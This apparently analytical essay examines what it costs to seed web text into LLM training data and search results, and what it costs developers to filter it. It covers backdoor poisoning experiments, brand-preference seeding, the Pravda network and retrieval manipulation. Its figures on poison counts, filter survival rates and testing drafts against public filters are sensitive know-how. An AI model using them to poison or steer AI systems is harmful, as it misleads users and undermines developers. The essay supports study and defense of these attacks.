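# The economics of seeding AI training data and of defending against it

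## How web text reaches a model, and what it costs to seed it

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn most of what they know from text that their developers gather from the web. Anyone can publish on the web, and some people now do so to change models that later train on their text or search it. This is called seeding, and a seeder is any person or organization that does it, whatever the motive. Developers discard much of the web's text before training, mainly to get rid of junk, but seeded text must pass the same filters to enter the training data. Both seeding and filtering cost money, and much of the disagreement about how worried to be is over which is cheaper.

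### From a web page to a model

Suppose somebody puts up a short page claiming that Citroën makes better cars than Renault. Before a model can learn from the page, a crawler (a program that follows links and saves copies of pages) has to find it. Some developers run their own crawlers, and many take pages from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that gives its archive away. By its own account, Common Crawl publishes a new crawl about once a month, typically of more than two billion pages, and its archive exceeds ten petabytes. It cites a 2024 Mozilla Foundation study, which found that at least 64 percent of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 had trained on filtered versions of Common Crawl's data.

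Common Crawl's crawler visits only part of the web. It orders its visits by harmonic centrality, a measure of how near a site is to the well-linked core of the web, so a new page that nobody links to may wait a long time for a visit. It obeys robots.txt, the file in which a site's owner can tell crawlers to keep out. It also saves a page's raw HTML without running any scripts, so the copy lacks any text that a script would load.

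Developers put crawled pages through a curation pipeline to produce a corpus, the body of text on which they train a model. Extraction software strips out menus and boilerplate and keeps the prose. Rule-based filters drop pages from blocklisted addresses and pages that are too short, too repetitive or too full of symbols. For an English corpus, a language filter drops text in other languages. Another program removes duplicates. A quality classifier, which is a small model, then scores the remaining documents by their similarity to chosen examples of good text, such as Wikipedia articles or educational pages, and the developer keeps those above a threshold.

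Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, measured these steps for one kind of seeding, comments left under other people's web pages. To avoid spamming real sites, they simulated the process. They scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 crawl, replaced the comments they found with their own text, and ran the results through the tools used to build Dolma 3, the open corpus of the Olmo 3 models. Only 3.4 percent of the pages had comments, and extraction kept 71.9 percent of the planted ones. Then 28.8 percent of the pages passed the rule-based filters, 40.4 percent of those passed the language filters, and 47.1 percent of those passed the quality classifier. Removing duplicates made no difference. Together, the filters let through about 5.5 percent. Once pages without comments and losses in extraction are included, 0.13 percent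 of randomly chosen pages would carry a planted comment into the corpus. Web advertisements, which Graf and colleagues also tried, never reached the corpus because the saved copy of a page doesn't include the ad's text. All these figures describe a single open pipeline, and the large laboratories may well crawl and filter differently.

If the Citroën page survives, it becomes one document among billions in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text from the corpus. In post-training, the developer then fine-tunes the model on example answers to turn it into an assistant. This stage doesn't normally include seeded web pages, but it can weaken the effect they had in pretraining.

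Web text can reach a model much faster through retrieval. Many assistants search the web as they answer, and a page that turns up in the search can affect an answer within days of publication, without any training. Retrieval is also easier to correct. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, points out that a developer can block an offending domain at once. DFRLab sees no remedy short of retraining from scratch for text that has already shaped a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. That is probably too strong, given what post-training can do, but blocking a domain doesn't fix a model already trained on its text.

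### What seeders are after

The technical literature has mostly studied backdoors, which are behaviors that a model shows only when a user types a particular trigger phrase, such as producing gibberish or complying with a request it would otherwise refuse. Belief seeding is meant to change what a model asserts or prefers in ordinary use, without a trigger. For instance, it might change which carmaker the model recommends or whom it blames for a war.

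This difference affects cost. A trigger phrase can be a string that occurs nowhere else in the corpus, so the seeded documents have no competition. That may be part of why about 250 of them have been enough to plant a backdoor in experiments. A seeded belief competes with everything else in the corpus on the subject. Graf and colleagues expect less competition in languages with little text online, where a seeder can more easily make up a large share of the total. But belief seeding has an advantage when developers have a model rephrase web text before training on it, as some do. When Graf and colleagues simulated this, the rephrasing removed the odd-looking strings of the other attacks but preserved roughly two-thirds of the seeded claims.

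Some seeders try to shape a model's beliefs about itself. A corpus contains a lot of text about AI, from science fiction to research papers, and a model may draw on it when it has to act as an AI system. Someone who believes this might publish stories about trustworthy or mutinous machines in the hope that a later assistant will behave like them. Like belief seeding, this method has no trigger. But the seeder wants to change how the model behaves by changing its beliefs about itself, so a test of its opinions on cars or a war would not detect success.

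### Who seeds

State propagandists want models to repeat a government's version of events. Marketers want models to know and recommend a company, and their paid press releases sometimes end up in training data. When DFRLab gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the name of one company promoted this way, the model reliably produced its phone number and web address. Protesters against AI want to make models worse or more expensive to build, so they publish text meant to spoil a training corpus. Advocates want future models to give weight to a cause, such as animal welfare or AI safety, and may simply publish what they sincerely think.

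The best-documented case is the Pravda network, a collection of websites that pose as news portals for particular countries and carry pro-Kremlin material. VIGINUM (2024), the French government's watchdog for foreign disinformation, exposed it under the name Portal Kombat after finding that the sites shared an IP address on a server in Russia, a page architecture and external links. TigerWeb, a Crimea-based web company founded by the web developer Yevgeny Shevchenko, runs the network. In July 2025 the European Union sanctioned the company and its founder for what its diplomatic service, the EEAS, described as spreading pro-Russian content aimed at several Western countries.

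The network needs almost no writers because software copies articles from Russian state media and posts from Telegram channels, translates them and publishes them around the clock. DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026) names the news agencies TASS and RIA Novosti as the two largest sources.

Estimates of the Pravda network's size vary. *The Who and How of Ten Years of Russian Disinformation*, a guide from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites for reliability, gives 280 sites in 49 languages and about 6.3 million articles in 2025, or about 17,000 a day. DFRLab reported more than 150 sites and more than 80 languages in April 2026. The figures for earlier years are also hard to reconcile. NewsGuard estimated over 3.6 million articles for 2024 alone, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread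 propaganda via chatbots*. DFRLab's *Russia’s Pravda network in numbers*, which used data collected from the sites themselves, counted 3.7 million for the whole period from summer 2023 to April 2025. The safest estimate is therefore "millions a year". Output is not rising everywhere. The German broadcaster NDR found over 800,000 articles on the German site in three years, an average of more than 700 a day, but only about 100 a day in June 2026, according to Volný.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*.

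The idea that the network exists to seed models is only an inference, though a reasonable one. American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* says that the group, which studies disinformation and coined the phrase "LLM grooming" for this practice, found the pages so unpleasant for humans to use that it inferred their main purpose was automated distribution. DFRLab also describes the sites as a way around EU sanctions on Russian outlets, a purpose that requires human readers. The evidence of intent is more direct for another Russian operation. Bloomberg obtained 73 internal documents of the Social Design Agency, a sanctioned Kremlin contractor. According to InternetUA's retelling in *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026), the documents set out plans for Wikipedia-style reference sites to sway search engines and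 chatbots, with about 200,000 pages for Germany alone.

Publishing a large volume of articles does not guarantee influence over models. Tests of the Pravda network's effect on chatbots disagree. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) notes that some found chatbots repeating the network's claims as often as 33 percent of the time, while ISD's own testing found that popular models rarely cite its sites. DFRLab counted only about 40,000 of the network's English-language pages in Common Crawl as of November 2025, although the main English site had already published 257,800 articles by that April.

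### What a seeded document costs

Most seeded text, then, gets lost on the way, and a seeder has to pay for the lost text as well. Let *n* be the number of seeded documents that the seeder wants in the final corpus, and let *p* be the inclusion probability, the chance that one seeding attempt ends up as a document there. A hundred attempts yield 100 × *p* documents on average, so getting *n* of them takes about *n*/*p* attempts, and

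cost = fixed cost + (*n*/*p*) × (cost of writing + cost of placing).

The fixed cost is what the seeder pays once, regardless of how many texts follow. It covers software, domains, and the wages of the person who sets up the operation. The seeder also pays for writing and placement on each attempt.

In an example with invented numbers, a seeder wants 200 documents in a corpus and one attempt in a hundred succeeds, so the job takes 20,000 attempts. Each text costs 10 cents to write and 40 cents to place, so the attempts cost $10,000. A fixed cost of $5,000 brings the total to $15,000, or $75 for each document that reaches the corpus. If the developer tightens the filters so that only one attempt in two hundred succeeds, the seeder needs 40,000 attempts and the total rises to $25,000. A language model that wrote the texts for free would save the seeder $2,000 under the original filters. With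 these numbers, the filter affects the total far more than the cost of writing does, but if placing a text cost one cent, the two effects would be nearly equal. For an operation like the Pravda network, the cost of writing must already be close to zero.

The quantity *n*/*p* is an average, and it would be a good guide if attempts succeeded or failed independently of one another. Our invented seeder would then usually end up with between 170 and 230 documents. But one blocklist entry can remove every page on a domain, and sites that share a server and page design are easy to remove together. A seeder who relies on such sites could therefore end up with far more or far fewer documents than expected.

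The estimated cost also depends on what counts as an attempt. Graf and colleagues combine their inclusion probability with the figure of 250 documents and conclude that an attacker would have to try between 100,000 and a million web pages. That range allows for an inclusion probability somewhat lower than the 0.13 percent they measured, which would require about 190,000 attempts. Most of those attempts, however, only reveal that a page has no comment section, which costs almost nothing. If only posted comments count as attempts, the same data give an inclusion probability of about 4 percent and some 6,300 attempts, though the true number would be higher because the simulation ignored whatever defenses the sites have against automated posting. Either count is valid if the cost per attempt matches it. Multiplying 190,000 by the price of a posted comment would overstate the total cost about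 thirtyfold.

### From documents to influence

So far the formula gives the price of documents, but the seeder wants to change a model. The change each document produces varies so widely that a price "per unit of influence" is meaningless without a specific model and a measured change, such as "a working backdoor in model X" or "a ten-point shift in preference in model Y".

The second half of the work by Graf and colleagues shows why. They pretrained five small models, with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers), and mixed in passages that favored one of two rivals: Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, Pfizer over Moderna. They then measured how often each model gave a higher probability to a statement favoring the seeded side than to the same statement with the names swapped. A model with no preference would score 50 percent. Without seeding, the largest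 model scored 52.5 percent. When seeded passages made up 0.001 percent of its training tokens (the word fragments that models process), it scored 63.7 percent. A hundred times as much seeded text raised the score to 71.5 percent, so each further point takes much more text. Model size also matters, since the smallest model moved by only three points at the lowest share of seeded text.

After fine-tuning as an assistant, the largest model was only 2.3 points above its unseeded counterpart at the lowest dose and 2.6 points above it at the highest. The lowest dose had been enough to shift the pretrained model by at least ten points, but no dose in the experiment shifted the assistant made from it by that much.

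Even the lowest dose, 0.001 percent of the training tokens, took roughly ten thousand passages for the largest model. Graf and colleagues trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so that model saw some 52 billion tokens. The dose was therefore 520,000 tokens, at around 50 tokens per passage. The resulting shift in brand preference mostly disappeared in fine-tuning. By comparison, 250 documents were enough to create a backdoor.

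## Four views of who has the advantage

Hardly anyone has written at length about whether seeders or defenders have the lasting cost advantage. Four views appear in discussion sections, ethics statements, appendices and blog posts, often as asides. Some researchers think seeders have the advantage, while others think defenders do. Other writers consider the training corpus a lesser target than search results, which are cheaper and faster to influence. One can also argue that seeding can't be separated from ordinary persuasion, so there is no well-defined attack whose cost could be estimated.

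### Seeders have the advantage

Earlier research on pretraining mostly assumed that a seeder had to control a fixed percentage of the corpus. If that were true, developers would have less to worry about, because corpora grow along with models. If a backdoor needed one document in every thousand, a seeder would need a million documents in a corpus of a billion, and ten million in a corpus of ten billion. The developer would make the attack ten times as expensive by training on more text, which it wants to do anyway.

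Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, argue that the absolute number of documents matters instead. ("Poisoning" is the technical term for planting harmful text in training data.) In their experiments, about 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models of very different sizes. They conclude that attacks get easier as models grow. A bigger corpus draws on more of the web, so a seeder has more places to put text but needs hardly any more documents. Larger models also tend to learn from fewer examples, which may make up for the extra clean text that dilutes the seeded documents. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, took part in the study and, in its post on the results, called writing 250 documents trivial compared with writing millions.

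A developer could filter more strictly, but that only changes *p*, the inclusion probability, and a seeder can compensate by making more attempts, as Graf and colleagues assume in their estimate. Their hypothetical seeder has no special access and doesn't know which pages a crawler will visit, but can make up for this with enough attempts. They add that current filters judge whole documents by general quality and are not designed to detect hostile text. In their simulation, pages with planted comments survived the filters nearly as often as pages with the original comments.

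Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) make the argument most bluntly in *TARE*, where they call filtering a "constant-factor tax". If a filter removes 90 percent of seeded documents, the seeder submits ten times as many, so 250 becomes 2,500. If it removes 99 percent, the seeder submits 25,000, which Xu and colleagues don't consider a barrier on the scale of the web. They think the useful measure of any filter is how much extra work it forces on the seeder, and they say that none of the defense papers they surveyed reports it.

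That passage deserves less weight than its confident tone suggests. *TARE* is about measuring how much accuracy a model loses when someone removes a backdoor from it, mostly in image classifiers, and its remarks on filtering are in an appendix on the threat model. Xu and colleagues reproduced the 250-document result, but they calculated the "tax" rather than measuring it on a real filter. The calculation is correct under two assumptions, both of which the paper states. The first is that an extra document costs almost nothing. If placement costs real money, having to make a hundred times as many attempts may well be a barrier. The second is that the filter catches or misses each document more or less independently. That doesn't hold for pages on a single blocklisted domain, where adding more pages achieves nothing.

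Xu and colleagues also argue that the seeder has an advantage after training. A developer that discovers a backdoor could go back to a copy of the model saved before the first seeded document. But if 250 documents are spread evenly through training, the first will on average appear about 0.4 percent of the way in, so the developer would have to redo almost all the training. Rolling back takes little retraining only if the seeded documents sit together in a part of the data that the developer can identify.

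The blogger vgel makes a popular version of the case for seeders in *I'm worried about adversarial training data*, writing that planting data takes no more than posting it publicly and, at worst, getting it past "some dumb deduplication script". This underrates curation pipelines, since filters other than deduplication stopped most of the planted comments in the simulation by Graf and colleagues. Someone who accepts the multiplier argument would reply that the seeder only needs to post more.

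### Defenders have the advantage

Souly and colleagues also give the best argument for the opposite view. In their ethics statement, they argue that the attacker has to choose the seeded documents first, and the defender can then inspect both the dataset and the trained model and adapt. They therefore expect publishing their results to motivate defenders more than it encourages attackers. Anthropic repeats the argument in its post and describes poisoning as "somewhat defense-favored".

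The order of moves might matter. Suppose a seeder publishes 5,000 pages in January and a developer assembles a corpus in the autumn from the year's crawls. If somebody invents a better detector over the summer, the developer can run it on the January pages, but the seeder can't rewrite the copies that the crawler saved. The developer can also run several detectors on the same corpus, or notice something odd in the finished model and search the corpus for the cause. Large developers rarely publish their corpora, so the seeder may never learn whether the pages got in. The seeder also has to wait for a finished model before looking for any effect, and because that may take many months, it is hard to learn from failure.

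Anthropic gives a further reason to think that the result on document numbers doesn't help attackers much. It says their main difficulty was always getting text they control into the corpus, not the exact number of documents, because an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could always make the page bigger. Anthropic offers no experiment to support this, and the rules on length and repetition that many pipelines apply might exclude a very long page. But the general point seems right. Knowing that you need 250 documents is of little use if you can't get any of them in. Any documents that do get in must still have an effect after post-training and any defenses aimed specifically at poisoning.

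Souly and colleagues made this argument to justify publication, so they were asking who gains from knowing about the attack. They did not estimate what either side spends. Anthropic also qualified the claim with "somewhat", which was lost when The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that defenders have the upper hand. A developer can inspect a corpus and still miss the poisoned documents, and it has to pay for the inspection and needs some idea of what to look for. Souly and colleagues call for defenses that work at scale against a small, constant number of poisoned documents, which suggests that they don't think developers have solved the problem.

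The advantage of moving last would also shrink if seeders could practice against defenses. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a research note about insiders and hackers, treats moving last as a structural advantage for defenders but says that attackers who can practice against the defender's audits may have a very strong advantage of their own. Web seeders can already do some of this by running publicly released filters on their own drafts, as Graf and colleagues assume. Developers who publish their data sources and tools are the most exposed to this kind of practice.

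Souly and colleagues provide the best case for both sides without contradicting themselves. They are comparing large models with small ones when they write that attacks become easier, and the defender with the attacker when they write that the defender can adapt afterwards. Attacks could therefore get easier every year and still be harder than defending against them.

The two claims also concern different parts of the seeder's costs. The experiments are about *n*, the number of documents that must be in the corpus. The order of moves affects *p*, the chance that a document gets in, because a developer can lower it by adapting its filters. It also affects how much the seeded documents achieve once they are there. Souly and colleagues put their documents straight into the training data, so their results provide little evidence about *p*. They also say they haven't shown a backdoor surviving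 realistic post-training. Their findings are therefore consistent with either side's view of the overall cost.

### Search results are the better target

A seeder may not need to change the model to get an assistant to repeat a claim. The blogger Ron Stoner makes this case most directly in *Or How I Learned To Poison The LLM Supply Chain*. He argues that anyone targeting the training corpus has to get text into it months or years before it has the intended effect, and that the text then has to survive filters and later training. He wanted to test a "cheaper, easier, and faster" version, so he targeted retrieval. An assistant that searches the web relies on whatever ranks highest for the question, and Stoner thinks it can't tell a real source from a site somebody registered last week.

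He invented a world championship for a card game and named himself the champion, and several assistants repeated the claim. He deliberately picked a subject nobody else had written about, so his text had no competition. His success is therefore better evidence about obscure questions than about widely covered ones, such as who started a war. He expects the stakes to rise as companies deploy agents, which are AI systems that take actions as well as answer questions. If an agent looks up a vendor's policy and acts on it, whoever controls the page partly controls what the agent does.

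Researchers who study AI search agree with him that manipulation is easy. In 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*, a Cornell researcher named Triedman says that influencing AI answers is about as easy as posting in the right forums and avoiding the moderators for as long as possible. Help Net Security's *Using Reddit to manipulate AI search results is surprisingly easy* adds that the attacker needs no access to the model, its prompts or its search system, only the ability to post on a public platform. The researchers tested their method in their own framework to avoid polluting real sites, so their work doesn't show how quickly moderators would have removed the posts.

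People sometimes mistake evidence about search for evidence about training. In *Poisoning AI Training Data*, the security expert Bruce Schneier quotes a reporter who put a false article about hot-dog-eating journalists on his own website and found chatbots repeating it within a day. The chatbots almost certainly found the article by searching, because a developer doesn't crawl, filter and retrain in a day, but Schneier introduces the story by saying that creating a website is all it takes to poison training data. Anyone who counts stories like this as successful attacks on training will overestimate how easy it is to seed the corpus.

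In *LLMs grooming or data voids*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) asked four chatbots about claims from the Pravda network. The chatbots rarely cited the network's sites, and when they did, it was nearly always in reply to narrow questions that closely matched its stories. Alyukov and colleagues blame "data voids", topics on which reliable sources have published so little that a search turns up whatever exists. They think the danger to ordinary users is small, because a user would have to ask a very specific question about a poorly covered topic and the chatbot's safeguards would also have to fail.

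Alyukov and colleagues also take their results as evidence against successful seeding of the training data, because they think it would have produced references to the network across many kinds of question. Citations are probably a poor test of this, since links show what a search found and a model could repeat a claim it learned in training without linking to anything. They also counted answers that supported the false claims, and those were rare too. But they don't rule out deliberate manipulation of search, since they accept that somebody can create a data void on purpose.

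Stoner concedes that the effect of targeting search may not last, whereas he calls the effect of a false Wikipedia entry on the models that train on it "effectively permanent". So his argument applies best to a seeder who wants quick results on a narrow subject. It applies less well to someone who hopes to change a model's general leanings or its beliefs about itself, because an assistant doesn't search before everything it does.

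If Stoner is right about the costs, a lack of successful attacks on training data would be weak evidence that the filters work, because seeders might have found something easier to do. A developer that spent heavily on screening its corpus would also be protecting a target that seeders have less reason to attack.

### There is no separate attack to price

Nobody seems to have argued in full that seeding is just persuasion, but several writers supply parts of the argument. Triedman told 404 Media that AI search systems which read the top results and repeat them are "explicitly doing what they're trained to do". On that account, repeating a planted comment is not a malfunction. Help Net Security notes that planted text is more likely to appear in AI answers with generative engine optimization, a set of techniques for getting content into those answers. Ordinary marketers use the same techniques.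 *All you need to poison an LLM is 13 words*, a blog post on the same research, compares the business of selling this service to the older trade in search-engine rankings. The post opposes the practice and predicts a flood of spam in public forums, but the comparison implies that poisoning a model and promoting a client can be the same activity.

In the strongest version of the argument, an enthusiast and a paid seeder each publish a web page recommending Citroën over Renault in the same words. A model learns the same thing from either page, because the pages differ only in their writers' motives, which aren't in the text. A filter that removes one will remove the other. Graf and colleagues used similar passages in their experiment. These were short recommendations of one brand, with reasons such as comfort or reliability, that a real owner might well have written. Advocates who publish sincere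 beliefs in the hope of influencing future models are an even harder case, since they are seeding and speaking honestly at the same time.

If this is right, it is unclear how to measure the defender's performance. Calculating the share of seeded documents a filter catches requires first deciding which documents are seeded, and a filter strict enough to stop every opinion from someone with a stake in the matter would remove much of what people think.

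In *LLM Grooming*, Danet (2025) defines grooming as the large-scale contamination of training data through systematic flooding of public sources with biased or deceptive content, and distinguishes it from classical data poisoning, which corrupts datasets that developers have curated. Bias isn't a very useful criterion, because most advocacy is biased. Flooding and deception are more promising, since investigators can look for them without judging anyone's opinions, as VIGINUM did with the Pravda sites. Alyukov and colleagues also assume that manipulation can be distinguished, since they treat it and data voids as rival explanations.

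The argument that there is no line between propaganda and sincere enthusiasm also has much less force against backdoors. A backdoor may rely on a strange phrase followed by gibberish, which nobody would write to persuade a human reader. Even for belief seeding, the argument complicates only the cost of defense. Moving a particular model's preference by ten points costs the same whether a propagandist or an enthusiast pays for it, so one can still price the influence. But it is hard to define the cost of stopping the propagandist while leaving the enthusiast alone.

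### Where the views part

People who hold these views could accept most of the same experiments and still disagree, because they make different assumptions about things that few have measured. Evidence could answer each of these questions:

- Does the number of documents needed stay nearly constant for the largest models, and for beliefs as well as simple backdoors? If a belief needs a fixed share of the text on its subject, growing corpora do protect developers, at least on popular subjects.
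- When a developer tightens a filter, do a seeder's documents fail one by one or all together? The "constant-factor tax" assumes the former.
- What does it cost to place one more document on a site that crawlers visit and filters accept? If the answer is close to nothing, seeders can afford to lose almost everything they publish.
- Can a developer find a few hundred seeded documents in an entire corpus without discarding a great deal of good text? Moving last is worth little to a developer that can't.
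- How much better do seeders do when they can test drafts against a copy of the filter? A large improvement would weaken the argument from the order of moves.
- Do seeded backdoors and beliefs survive the post-training that developers actually use?
- For the same money, does a seeder change more answers through search or through training, and how long does each effect last?
- Can a reviewer who sees only the text tell seeded documents from sincere ones? If not, can the reviewer do it with records of servers, accounts and payments?
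- Which seeders would give up if their costs rose tenfold? A marketer probably would once seeding cost more than it earned, but a government might not.
- How far would the cost of screening fall for each developer if several of them shared the work?

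## How many seeded documents it takes to change a model

In the cost formula, *n* is the number of seeded documents that must be in the corpus. There is now good evidence that *n* stays nearly constant for simple backdoors as the corpus grows, but much less evidence that it does for beliefs, which have to compete with honest text.

### Counting in percentages

Researchers used to measure seeded text as a percentage of the training data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) pretrained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, and mostly assumed that an attacker wrote 0.1 percent of the text. They thought this was realistic because an attacker could control more than that through Wikipedia alone. Earlier work had estimated that someone who timed their edits well could alter at least 6.5 percent of English Wikipedia in the copies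 that developers download. Wikipedia made up 4.3 percent of the 2024 corpus, so such a person could control about 0.27 percent of the whole.

Three of their attacks were backdoors meant to make a model produce gibberish, repeat its private instructions or comply with harmful requests. The fourth was belief seeding, with dialogs that always favored one product over another (such as HP printers over Epson) or always got a fact wrong (such as saying that California is larger than Texas). They also tested the gibberish backdoor with less poisoned data. It clearly worked when that data made up 0.001 percent of the corpus, even after post-training, but not at 0.0001 percent.

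Zhang and colleagues trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens. A dose of 0.001 percent was therefore always a million tokens, so the experiment couldn't show whether the percentage or the number of tokens mattered.

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber and colleagues (2025) had a chatbot write false medical articles and mixed them into training data. Their smaller models had 1.3 billion parameters and trained on 31.4 billion tokens, of which the false articles made up 0.5 or 1 percent. That is a lot of text to replace, because the topics averaged well over 200,000 mentions each, according to Kowatek's *It's remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs*, so they used vaccine misinformation to look for the smallest dose that still had an effect. In the result quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, replacing one million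 of 100 billion tokens led to 4.8 percent more harmful content. This took 2,000 articles, which cost $5 to generate. Scores on standard language benchmarks didn't change, as the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* notes, so a developer who relied on those tests would have missed the problem.

Alber and colleagues then estimated what a similar attack on Llama 2, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take. In the passage that Kowatek quotes, they put it at 40,000 articles for under $100. They multiplied the number of articles by twenty because the corpus is twenty times as large. If the number needed does not grow with the corpus, 2,000 would be enough. The difference hardly matters for the cost of writing, since $100 is also very little, but it matters much more for placement, because a seeder who needs 40,000 articles has to put 38,000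 more of them where crawlers will visit and filters will accept them.

### The 250-document experiment

Souly and colleagues designed their experiment to separate the effect of the number of seeded documents from the effect of their share of the training data. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for using computing power efficiently, so the larger models saw far more clean text. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double that amount of data to vary the corpus size while keeping the model size fixed. For each of these eight combinations, they inserted 100, 250 or 500 seeded documents at random points in training and ran each setup three times, producing 72 models.

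Souly and colleagues used the gibberish backdoor from Zhang and colleagues. Each seeded document began with a snippet of ordinary text, followed by the trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. To test a model, they gave it 300 unseen snippets, with and without the trigger, and measured the perplexity of its output, which is high when text is improbable, as gibberish is. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

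The attack failed at every model size with 100 documents and succeeded at every size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035 percent of the usual corpus for the smallest model and 0.00016 percent for the largest. If success depended on the share of the corpus, matching the smallest model's share would have taken around 5,400 documents for the largest model and would take more than 200,000 for a corpus of ten trillion tokens.

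The charts Anthropic published with the study show when the backdoor took hold. The smallest model began producing gibberish after training on roughly 150 to 250 seeded documents, whether its corpus was half, equal to or double the usual size. The two largest did so after only a little over 100. With 250 documents, the smallest model also ended up with the weakest backdoor, so if size made any difference, it made larger models easier to backdoor. The charts suggest that 250 is just the smallest number anyone tried that worked, and that the real threshold for the larger models may be much closer to 100.

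The older gibberish result fits this quite well. Zhang and colleagues found a clear effect from one million tokens but not from 100,000, while Souly and colleagues succeeded with 420,000 tokens and failed with about 168,000. The comparison is rough because the seeded documents differed and Zhang's team tested its models after post-training.

Gibberish might be unusually easy to teach, so Souly and colleagues also tried a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. To save money, they continued training a half-trained 6.9-billion-parameter model from Pythia, an open family of models, instead of pretraining one from scratch. They mixed in seeded text at rates from 0.1 to 5 percent. Success again depended on how many seeded samples the model had seen and hardly at all on the rate.

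Models train on batches, which are groups of samples that they process in a single step. When many seeded samples landed in the same batch, the model needed more of them in total. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model has to take a certain number of separate steps on seeded text, but they haven't tested this. In another experiment they filled whole batches of 1,024 samples with seeded text, and the backdoor was working well after four batches, or about 4,100 samples, whether they started a quarter of the way through Pythia's training or almost at the end. So the amount of clean text the model had already seen made no difference, but 250 is clearly not a universal figure.

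They found the same pattern when they seeded fine-tuning data, which people who publish on the web normally can't reach. In a formula they fitted to their results for Llama 3.1 8B, the required number grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size. Going from 1,000 training examples to 100,000 would then require only three or four more seeded ones, although they warn that other formulas could fit equally well. The learning rate, which sets how strongly each training step adjusts the model, mattered far more. When they lowered it sixteenfold for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, the number of seeded examples needed for an 80 percent success rate rose from 20 to 90. A developer's training settings may therefore affect *n* more than the size of its dataset does.

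Souly and colleagues tested a narrow set of backdoors, and they don't know whether more complex behavior, such as an agent taking harmful actions in particular situations, needs more data. Anthropic adds that the pattern may not hold for larger models, and that earlier work found it harder to plant backdoors in code or bypass safety training than to produce gibberish. The largest corpus in the experiment had 260 billion tokens, while developers now train on trillions, so applying the result to a commercial model means extrapolating more than tenfold. I still expect the number to stay nearly constant for simple backdoors, because it changed little over the range they tested.

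### Why beliefs may be different

Unlike a trigger phrase, a seeded belief competes with other documents on the same subject, and the number of those documents may grow with the corpus. For example, a corpus ten times as large probably contains about ten times as many car reviews, forum arguments and sales figures about Citroën and Renault.

Suppose a model's opinion follows the balance of the text on a subject. Let *h* be the number of honest documents on it and *q* the share of all documents on it that the seeder needs. Then

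*n* = *h* × *q*/(1 − *q*),

or whatever minimum a model needs to learn anything at all, if that is larger. Say the seeder needs a tenth of the text. If the corpus has 9,000 honest documents comparing the two carmakers, that takes 1,000 seeded ones. If the developer moves to a corpus with 90,000, it takes 10,000. For a company that only nine honest pages mention, the formula gives a single document, so the minimum is what counts. A constant number and a constant share could therefore both be right, the first for obscure subjects and the second for popular ones.

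This guess about how models learn could easily be wrong. Larger models tend to learn more from each example, which might offset the effect of the extra unseeded text. Much of that text may also not compete with the seeded documents, since a review of a Renault need not mention Citroën.

### What the brand experiment suggests

Graf and colleagues' training experiment bears on this, though they didn't design it to separate number from share. For each of their three pairs of brands, they wrote 60 short questions with answers favoring one brand, put 40 into the corpus and kept 20 for testing. The largest model's corpus was twenty times the size of the smallest model's. They also varied the format, labeling the passages as a chat, as questions and answers, or not at all. At the highest dose, all three formats moved the pretrained models by 17 to 21 points.

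The table gives the results for the chat format before any post-training. Each cell shows the approximate number of seeded tokens, then how many points further the model leaned toward the seeded brand than an unseeded model of the same size. Graf and colleagues report the seeded shares and the shifts but not the token counts, which come from multiplying 40 tokens per parameter by the number of parameters and the seeded share.

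| Parameters | 0.001% seeded | 0.01% seeded | 0.1% seeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 26,000: +3.0 | 260,000: +9.5 | 2.6 million: +18.6 |
| 150 million | 60,000: +4.7 | 600,000: +16.0 | 6 million: +20.1 |
| 260 million | 104,000: +6.5 | 1.04 million: +15.1 | 10.4 million: +19.6 |
| 709 million | 284,000: +11.1 | 2.8 million: +17.6 | 28.4 million: +20.7 |
| 1.3 billion | 520,000: +11.2 | 5.2 million: +18.7 | 52 million: +19.0 |

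If only the share mattered, the shifts in each column would be about equal. They are at 0.1 percent, and Graf and colleagues describe the effect as roughly stable across model sizes, particularly at higher doses. But at 0.001 percent, the largest model shifted almost four times as far as the smallest. The shifts in the right-hand column may be similar only because the effect stops growing at around 20 points.

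Overall, the shift follows the number of seeded tokens more closely than it follows their share of the corpus. About 260,000 seeded tokens moved the 65-million-parameter model by 9.5 points, and about 284,000 moved the 709-million-parameter model by 11.1, even though its corpus was eleven times as large. This fits the idea that the number of seeded tokens needed stays constant as the corpus grows. Another pair fits less well, since about 600,000 tokens moved the 150-million-parameter model by 16 points, while 520,000 moved the largest model by only 11.2. Dilution by honest text could explain some of that gap.

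This arithmetic is weak evidence. Each pair of brands had only 20 test questions, and Graf and colleagues report no repeat runs, so a difference of a few points could be chance. Model size also rose with corpus size, and a larger model may have learned more from each passage, hiding the effect of the extra honest text. The backdoor experiment addressed this problem by using half-size and double-size corpora, but the brand experiment had no equivalent.

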